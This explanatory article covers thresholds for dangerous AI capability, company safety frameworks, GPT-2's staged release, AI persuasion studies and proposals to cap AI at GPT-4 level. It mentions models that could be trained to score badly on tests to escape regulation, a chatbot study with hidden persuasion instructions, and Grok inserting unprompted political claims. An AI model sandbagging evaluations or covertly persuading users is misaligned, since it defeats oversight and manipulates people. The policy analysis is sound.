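# Thresholds for dangerous AI capability and why past predictions of them proved inaccurate

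## What a danger threshold is and how it can be wrong

A danger threshold is a line that a company or government draws in advance to mark when an artificial intelligence (AI) model becomes dangerous enough to need extra rules or safeguards. A model is the program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers train it on vast amounts of text and other data instead of programming each ability individually, and they often find out what it can do only by testing it afterwards.

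That makes it hard to time rules well. A government that waits until a model has helped someone build a weapon acts too late, but treating every new model as a weapon would hold back many harmless ones. A threshold lets rule-makers decide in advance that models below a line can go ahead as usual, while models above it face tests, security measures or a halt. Since 2019 companies and legislators have set many thresholds, and models have already reached a good number of them. Some applied to models that turned out to be harmless. Others came after the danger had appeared or described a danger that nobody could test for, and some worked as intended.

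### Risk, capability and compute

The most direct way to set a danger threshold is to specify how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Older industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers the yearly risk of death to a member of the public from a single plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage.

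The risk of a biological attack planned with a chatbot is hard to estimate because nobody has a record of such attacks comparable to the long record of failures that aircraft engineers can count. Koessler and her co-authors consider estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable, so they would use risk thresholds mainly to decide what level of ability to test for. A company would first state how much risk it accepts. It would then map the paths from a model's abilities to harm (say, from instructions for growing a pathogen, to a group that acquires a weapon, to deaths) and work out how able a model must be before the risk passes the limit. Day to day, the company would test for that level of ability.

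A capability threshold defines danger by what a model can do. The standard example is "able to help a novice make a biological weapon." Testers can check a model's abilities more easily than its risk, but abilities alone don't determine risk, which also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether they can get hold of the model, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed that, as of 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. They warned that this can make capability thresholds too strict.

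A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, not on the model's abilities or the harm it causes. The reasoning is that larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models and that more capable models can do more damage, though both relationships are only approximate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes practical advantages of compute that the other measures lack. A developer can calculate the figure easily, and can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model yet to test. Outsiders such as the owner of the data centre can verify it. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms that can't afford to reach it.

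For these reasons Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter". A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and examine the model closely, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. As an exception, Heim and Koessler would let a regulator attach precautionary measures to the compute threshold itself, provided it can lift them later if they prove unnecessary. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, largely agree and add that any such law needs a way to update the threshold.

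There are reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. But if experience shows that models just above the threshold are harmless, the regulator should raise it. Algorithmic progress and cheaper computing also bring ever smaller developers within reach of any fixed threshold, and the paperwork is a greater burden for them.

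### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, not counting those used to run it afterwards. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimals. Pistillo and colleagues compare this total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, would be the car's speed.

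For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the total without any access to the developer's machines:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on, often a word or part of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that each token requires. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes roughly four more.

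Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 as an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and well below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

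One can also count chips and hours. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its top speed, by Heim and Koessler's arithmetic. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 405B would keep 10,000 of them busy for about twenty weeks, and in practice for longer, since chips in a large training run never hold their top speed. (Meta used a newer and faster chip.)

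The two methods will not agree exactly, but small differences have little effect on when developers cross a given threshold. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, and at that pace a 20% error shifts the date by only about seven weeks.

Deciding which compute to count is harder. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers refine the model with further training and other techniques. Heim and Koessler would leave these refinements out of the count. Fine-tuning, the most common of them, usually added only about 1% to the total when they wrote, and downstream companies often fine-tune models that someone else built, so regulators would have to measure the same model repeatedly. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts fine-tuning and even the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Both approaches have a weakness.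 Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so a developer can make a model far more capable while barely raising the official count.

### If-then commitments and the company frameworks

A threshold has no effect until someone attaches a consequence to it. AI companies mostly do this through if-then commitments: if a model reaches a certain capability, the company will put certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, explains that it chose this form in 2023 because it wanted a policy for risks that did not yet exist but might emerge quickly. The company could commit to what it would do if a model became able to help with a weapon without predicting when that would happen.

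A safety framework is a company document that links capability thresholds to safeguards in this way. The three best-known frameworks differ mainly in vocabulary and number of levels.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name that echoes laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft of the model and against its misuse for chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to fill them in once such models were closer. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has used ASLs only to describe safeguards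 it already maintains. For more capable models, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks developers for a strong argument that the models are safe, instead of the fixed list of controls in earlier versions.

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical when it opens a new route without precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them even during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This comparison measures uplift, which is how much better people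 do at a dangerous task with the model than with what they would otherwise have. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached Critical in hacking. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was already revising the framework.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), first published in May 2024, uses the term for a level of ability at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company takes additional measures. In April 2026 the company added a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching this level triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

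A few companies had already set danger thresholds before the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published policies of this type by December 2025.

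### Five kinds of error

A danger threshold can go wrong in at least five ways. The examples here are invented.

- It can fire too early. A law requires a licence for any model that passes a school chemistry exam, and years of unlicensed use abroad lead to no poisonings.
- It can fire too late. A bank regulator will step in once a model can carry out a fraud from start to finish, while thieves are already stealing millions with one that does nine steps out of ten.
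- It can measure the wrong thing. An agency inspects models by size, so a huge translation model goes through a year of review and a small one that designs toxins goes through none.
- It can be impossible to test. A company promises never to release a model that would double the chance of a terrorist attack over the next decade.
- Its authors can move it when a model reaches it. A developer vows to stop at a score of 80% on a hacking test, its new model scores 82%, and the week before the launch the limit becomes 90%.

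A threshold can be wrong in several of these ways at once, and one that measures the wrong thing will usually be triggered too early by some models and too late by others. Choosing the number carefully can't remove the tradeoff between too early and too late. Heim and Koessler point out that while nobody knows how much risk comes with a given amount of compute, a low threshold may cover too many models and a high one too few.

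The harm from a threshold that triggers too early depends on what happens when a model crosses it. Suppose a compute threshold covers nine harmless models for every dangerous one. It may be a good filter if crossing it leads to tests, much as a hospital accepts many false alarms from a cheap first screening, but it is a bad law if crossing it leads to a ban.

To go ahead without extra safeguards, a company has to show by tests that its model is below the danger threshold. An easy test can show this only while models fail it. Once models score so high that the test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, the test is saturated, and a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous either. Anthropic has found its pre-set capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected. Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell from the available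 tests whether they had passed it. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem when it drafts its thresholds. It sets thresholds for a danger only if, among other conditions, testers can build evaluations that closely track the harm. Dangers that don't meet the conditions go on a separate list for further research.

Changing a threshold is sometimes right, since new evidence can show that it was set at the wrong level. But Koessler and colleagues note that companies have strong incentives to decide after the fact that a risk is acceptable, and one of their arguments for stating a limit in advance is that it makes such motivated reasoning harder. A revision made in the week of a launch is therefore more suspect than one made a year before any model comes near the threshold.

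### Why hindsight misleads

If models pass a danger threshold and no attack follows, the company that warned they might help terrorists was not necessarily wrong, because it may never have predicted an attack. In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI accepts that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Anthropic applied safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, so its decision did not depend on predicting an attack.

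Safeguards may also have prevented the predicted harm. If a company blocks dangerous questions about pathogens and nobody builds a pathogen with its model, outsiders can't tell whether the blocking stopped anyone.

Even with no safeguards at all, the absence of a rare event is weak evidence about how likely it is. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, a hundred times lower. The first expert gives a year without a catastrophe a probability of 99%, and the second gives it 99.99%. An observer who starts out thinking the two are equally likely to be right should, after one such year, give the second expert about a 50.2% chance of being right. After ten such years, that chance rises to only about 52.5%.

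Better evidence does exist. Researchers can measure uplift in controlled trials, or study near misses and small-scale harm. Open-weight models offer a partial comparison, because users can strip out their safeguards: if an open-weight model has had the feared ability for years and nobody has done harm with it, the claim that safeguards elsewhere prevented a disaster loses some of its force. (Only some, for the reason in the previous paragraph.)

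### The arithmetic of precaution

Since a precaution can be worth taking against an event that will probably never happen, one needs a way to tell a reasonable precaution from an excessive one. Let *p* be the probability that a model without the safeguard leads to a certain harm, and *L* the loss if it does. The safeguard costs *C* and averts a share *r* of the loss. On average it saves *p* × *r* × *L*, so it pays for itself when that product is larger than *C*, or, rearranged, when

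*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

If the safeguard costs $20 million and would avert half of a $50 billion loss, then *rL* is $25 billion, and the safeguard is worth its cost once the probability of harm exceeds 0.08%, or one in 1,250.

Now suppose that the true probability is 0.1%. The safeguard saves $25 million on average and costs $20 million, so the company should buy it. Yet in 999 cases out of 1,000, no catastrophe would have happened even without the safeguard. A critic looking back at one of those cases would be right that the $20 million prevented nothing, but wrong to conclude that the company shouldn't have spent it.

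The break-even probability depends heavily on the assumptions. With a loss of $200 billion, which is closer to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, it drops to 0.02%. If malicious users bypass the safeguard so often that it averts only a tenth of the original $50 billion loss, the break-even probability rises to 0.4%. If the precaution is to withhold a useful model for a year, at a cost of $5 billion in lost benefits, the probability of harm must exceed 20% for the delay to be worthwhile, even assuming that it averts half of the $50 billion loss. A danger that easily justifies filtering certain questions may therefore fall far short of justifying a ban.

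The formula is also open to abuse, because nobody can measure *p* with any confidence. Supporters of a safeguard can name a loss so large that any cost seems small beside it, and opponents can deliberately give a low estimate of *p*. Koessler and colleagues list the temptation to produce artificially low estimates among the objections to risk thresholds. Setting a threshold also involves value judgements, such as how to weigh harms to some people against benefits to others and how to act under deep uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues regard governments as more legitimate judges of these questions than the companies.

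Still, the calculation is a fairer test of an old threshold than whether disaster struck. A precaution was a mistake if the evidence at the time gave the people who took it good reason to put the probability below *C*/(*rL*), or if they passed over a much cheaper safeguard that would have worked as well. It can also become a mistake later, if new evidence lowers the probability and the company or government keeps paying for the precaution. Heim and Koessler's condition that regulators be able to lift precautionary measures protects against this.

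## GPT-2 and the fear of machine-written text

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish it in full. AI researchers usually shared their models freely, so the refusal made news. OpenAI had no written danger threshold. It had built the model in four sizes and, after looking at what the largest one wrote, released only the smallest.

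The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given the opening of an article, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. About half its continuations were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes described fires burning under water.

### What OpenAI claimed

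OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists four main misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a version about a twelfth the size.

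The press remembered GPT-2 as the AI that was "too dangerous to release". The Next Web was still using the phrase in November, in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). OpenAI did not use the phrase or predict a catastrophe in its announcement. It called its decision to hold the model back an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit who would do so first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

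Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. That objection was fair in February, when OpenAI had published samples and a list of worries but no measurement of how convincing readers found the text and no evidence that anyone planned to misuse it.

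### Four sizes in nine months

In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release. It would publish successively larger versions, studying the effects of each before releasing the next, while selected research groups examined the unreleased ones. Two of these outside partners, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, ran a survey during the staged release, and the last column of the table gives their results.

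| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Mean credibility of its news stories (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | not tested |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of GPT-2's nine-month staged release, describes how Kreps and McCain ran their survey. Each of the three larger models wrote 300 news stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked out the better stories. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the sum, so a score of 7 corresponds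 to an average rating of 3 out of 4.

One reader noticed that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars, but many of those who spotted mistakes explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Some suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written the story. OpenAI reported in August that in an earlier survey, for which a person had selected the better samples, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*.

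The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave the small increase as a reason to publish the largest model. But a staged release compares each model with the one before, so small increases can add up to a large one without any single step looking dangerous. In this case, the total increase was only 0.84 points. The survey measured whether people found a story credible, not whether it changed their minds.

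Machine-written text was harder to detect than the reported accuracy figures suggest. A simple program that looked at the frequency of words and word pairs could distinguish GPT-2's text from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A better detector, built on another language model, reached about 95% on the largest. OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a machine wrote 10,000 of a million posts on a website, and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine posts. It catches 9,500 machine posts but wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so people wrote about five of every six posts it flags. At 99.9% accuracy, it wrongly flags 990.

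Solaiman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that big platforms look at how many accounts share an internet address, how fast someone posts and who is connected to whom, rather than relying on the text itself. A better text generator doesn't hide any of those signals.

OpenAI looked for actual misuse of GPT-2 on public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and found very little. Some people discussed how to misuse the model, but most of them had little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the interest to media attention after its announcement. It found no one writing code for spam or phishing. Governments and organised criminals are much harder to observe, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

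Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They gave it extra training on four sets of extremist writing, and it produced propaganda that broadly kept to each ideology. OpenAI could not find anybody outside a research centre doing this.

### The replication

In August, after OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version, two master's students at Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) explains that the two had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted code from a similar public project, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, and used about $50,000 of computing time provided by Google. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the texts they tried. They reasoned that if they could do it, many others could too, and that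 researchers needed such models to build defences.

A model of the feared size was freely available after six months, so for the last three months of its staged release, OpenAI was holding back only its own copy. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich, who had built a copy, intended to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Such restraint works only if everyone who can build the model agrees to it, and the number of people able to build it grows quickly. The blogger dynomight puts GPT-2's training compute at roughly 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

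dynomight also argues that secrecy about details protects little once a developer has shown what is possible, since the demonstration tells everyone else where to invest. If that is right, OpenAI gave away much of what it was guarding on the day it published the samples.

### Persuasion as a tracked danger

The worry about machine-written text came back in December 2023, this time as a formal capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the company's safety framework, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It rated models by the kind of human persuader they could match:

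- Low: a low-quality article.
- Medium: typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person.
- High: a "country-wide change agent", able to affect elections dramatically.
- Critical: a persuader who could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI would release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place. The company reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, but a model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill for almost nothing.

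Researchers can test the Medium level by comparing a model with ordinary people. They can't test High this way, because there is no standard change agent to compare a model with and a company can't run a trial on a whole country. OpenAI admitted that its levels were speculative.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework. The revised framework covers only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI stated that persuasion does not fit these criteria, without saying which ones it fails, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Persuasion is also absent from the framework's list of dangers for further research. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns it to the company's rules for model behaviour, restrictions on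 using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including work to detect and disrupt influence operations.

Critics told *Fortune* that this was a mistake (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, objected that models were becoming more persuasive and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution pointed to children and people in authoritarian states, for whom persuasion may be far more dangerous. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a troubling pattern if companies dropped risks from their frameworks just as their systems approached them. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the change. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before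 release and vaguer than the danger of a chemical or biological attack, so terms of service are a reasonable way to deal with it.

The anonymous researcher has a point about the High level, which was nearly impossible to test. But OpenAI could have replaced it with a better threshold, and instead it stopped pre-release testing for persuasion altogether. The criterion about remedies is also hard to apply to persuasion. Voters can in principle reverse a bad decision, but they have no reason to if someone has persuaded them it was a good one.

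### What the experiments found

Researchers outside the company frameworks have since measured persuasion on a large scale. In the biggest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. The most persuasive model tested without special training, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up for one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

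Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and people had feared only written messages from GPT-2. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry, added less than one point. A compute threshold would be a poor guide to the danger from persuasive models. Ten times more training compute added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5, apparently because OpenAI had refined them differently. When the researchers generated at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and had a second model choose the most persuasive, a small open-weight model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching an older GPT-4o trained with roughly fifty times the compute.

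The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the more they were pushed to do this, the more of those claims were wrong.

By the standard of the 2023 framework, models have probably passed Medium. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots shifted views on immigration by 0.203 scale points, while a human advocate shifted them by 0.135. But the human appeared in a video of a minute or less, so part of the gap may come from the format. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that talking with an AI changed candidate preference more than video advertisements typically do, in experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Nature Asia (2025) noted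 that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which makes it hard to say what would happen in a real campaign.

Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model that is good at mobilising supporters.

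All these participants were paid to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who didn't have to discuss politics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

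The hidden campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from the open conversation. In a hypothetical vote, the open conversation would make a difference of 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The main obstacle was getting the subject into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% still never saw a mention. Even if the whole effect came from the 60% who did, their opinions shifted by less than 0.06 standard deviations.

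This experiment covers one issue in one country, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might matter even at that rate. Still, it provides evidence on whether anyone will listen, which the risk also depends on, while the others measure only a capability. A chatbot that forces the subject into conversations attracts attention, as Grok did in May 2025 when it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into exchanges about baseball and sinus treatments.

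### A false alarm or a rehearsal

On one reading, GPT-2 was a false alarm. The full model has been public since 2019 and nobody can withdraw it, yet OpenAI looked for campaigns that used it and found none. A threshold that treats such a model as dangerous is set too low. The alarm also drew the attention of people who wanted to misuse the model, and it gave sceptics an example to cite whenever a company issues another warning.

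The other reading is that OpenAI was practising staged release. It called the decision an experiment on the first day, so this explanation was not invented afterwards. In November, when others had already released larger models, OpenAI kept to its schedule to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". The practice produced a detector for machine-written text and a template contract for sharing unreleased systems with researchers. Others copied the method, including the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which released their own text generator, Grover, in stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that some experts still recommended staged release four years later. It also records a failure in 2022, when Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and the model leaked after 12 days. Developers returned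 to restricted release in 2026 for models capable of hacking.

The rule that a precaution is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/(*rL*) helps show what was reasonable about the delay and what was not. The downside of delaying, *C*, was small because users had the smaller versions and selected researchers had the full one. But *r*, the share of the harm that the delay could avert, was also low, since any competent group with $50,000 could build a copy. After August, the delay did little to protect against spam and fake news. It had little downside as a rehearsal, and most of its value lay in what other developers learned from it.

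Looking back in 2024, Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later joined Anthropic, compared the problem to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right, in a passage that Willison quotes. That seems about right for persuasion, although OpenAI was also slightly wrong about the form it would take. OpenAI expected outsiders to flood the internet with cheap articles. The models that now change people's opinions do so in conversation, and the Grok episode points to a risk from whoever controls the chatbot. Neither withholding a model from the public nor banning customers from using it for political campaigns addresses that risk.

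## Proposals to stop AI at the level of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. OpenAI had held back its own model with GPT-2, but now people outside the company wanted a limit on all developers. Over the next year, several groups drafted rules that would have set a limit near GPT-4's level or far below it.

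### The six-month pause

The signatories asked whether society should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace people, and risk losing control of civilisation. They did not predict that the next model would do any of this, but objected that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and governments would work on regulators, liability rules and the tracking of large computing clusters.

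Nobody could say exactly where the threshold was, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute. A rival therefore could not check whether its next model would count as more powerful. The Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested training compute as a good proxy but gave no number. Institute staff also conceded in it that the governance work would take longer than six months, and hoped the pause would build political will for that work. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter demanded a "verifiable" pause without explaining how to verify it.

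No pause followed. A year later, the Institute's director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Governments had meanwhile begun some of the work planned for the pause. Aguirre's list of their actions includes Biden's executive order, the first international AI safety summit and the EU's AI Act.

In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) itself proposed a higher compute threshold. Under its system of tiers, 10^26 FLOP marked the potential for major harm, about five times the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Weaker systems with early signs of dangerous abilities would need registration and safety audits.

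### Lower lines and exam scores

Other groups proposed lower thresholds. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, suggested to the US Commerce Department that a system should count as "powerful", and face special rules, if it met any one of several criteria, such as 10^23 FLOP of training compute (roughly that of GPT-3, released in 2020), 80 billion parameters, or a score above 70% on MMLU. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. Guessing earns 25%, and GPT-4 scored 86%.

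The Future Society, a think tank, proposed a middle category for European law that began at 10^23 FLOP or 68% on MMLU. Developers in this category would have had to monitor their models in use and be able to withdraw them, which would have ruled out open-weight models. The campaign group PauseAI proposed requiring approval for models above a certain size, for example a billion parameters, which would have covered the full GPT-2.

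The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group unconnected with the Center for AI Safety, wanted a federal authority to license frontier AI. Its first definition required a licence for any model that scored at least 70% on MMLU or was trained on at least a trillion tokens. Critics commenting on its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, asked where the 70% came from. Thomas Larsen, the group's director, answered that the best open-weight model, Meta's Llama 2, scored 68.9%. He argued that regulating anything weaker would achieve little because people could use Llama 2 instead, while someone might build a stronger model up into something dangerous.

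That is a sensible reason not to set the threshold below 70%, but it bases the threshold on what Meta has already published rather than on any danger. Each new open release would make the old threshold pointless, and Larsen accepted that the group might set a higher one by the time a law passed.

The critics had strong practical objections. Dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%, and the data criterion covered nearly every open-weight language model released in the previous six months. One critic warned that a regulator with thousands of harmless models to approve would either become a nuisance to everyone or approve them all without proper review. Larsen dropped the data criterion and promised an exemption for existing open models, a fast track for clearly harmless models and, later, lower tiers that would require only reporting.

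An exam score is a poor legal trigger for other reasons too. MMLU measures book knowledge, and knowing some anatomy and contract law does not make a model able to build a weapon. The score also depends on how the tester words the questions. Careful prompting raised GPT-4's score to about 89%. A developer who wants to avoid regulation can also train a model to do badly on the test.

### The 2024 bill

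The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (April 2024) was a complete draft bill, which the blogger TheZvi went through clause by clause in *RTFB*. The bill imposed no duties on training runs that used less than 10^24 FLOP. Above that, developers would have to register their plans in advance and test the model every month. If the model reached 80% on any of several benchmarks, they would have to stop training and apply for permits. They would need separate permits for the hardware, for training, for possessing the model's parameters and for deploying it. Anyone who trained a model after being refused a permit could face a long prison sentence. Deliberately lowering a benchmark score to escape scrutiny would be a lesser crime.

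The draft exempted existing systems and told officials to weigh the risks and benefits of open-weight models. TheZvi, who supports licensing in principle, doubted that this could work. To get a deployment permit, a developer would need a plan for tracing the model, preventing its use in certain places, controlling later modifications and shutting it down if necessary. Nobody can do these things once the weights are public, so he concluded that any consistent regulator would have to refuse a permit for an open-weight model.

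He also thought 10^24 FLOP was too low. He noticed that the bill required officials to review the high-concern thresholds every year and fix any that were inadequate, but did not require them to relax any that had become unnecessary.

ControlAI, another campaign group, put its line at 10^25 FLOP and would have required a licence before training.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues against licensing in general. It argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, restricting it to a few approved companies will concentrate that power, while people who intend harm can steal a model or train their own. This argument is weaker against registration and testing, which let anyone build models.

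### How the lines scored

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, a rule of thumb that can be used to estimate when models crossed each compute threshold. BLOOM, a public research model with 176 billion parameters, was trained on 366 billion tokens and used about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon 180B, from the United Arab Emirates, was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and used about 3.8 × 10^24. The verdicts in the table are based on the duty attached to each threshold as well as the compute figure.

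| Proposal | Line | Duty | Open-weight model past the line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
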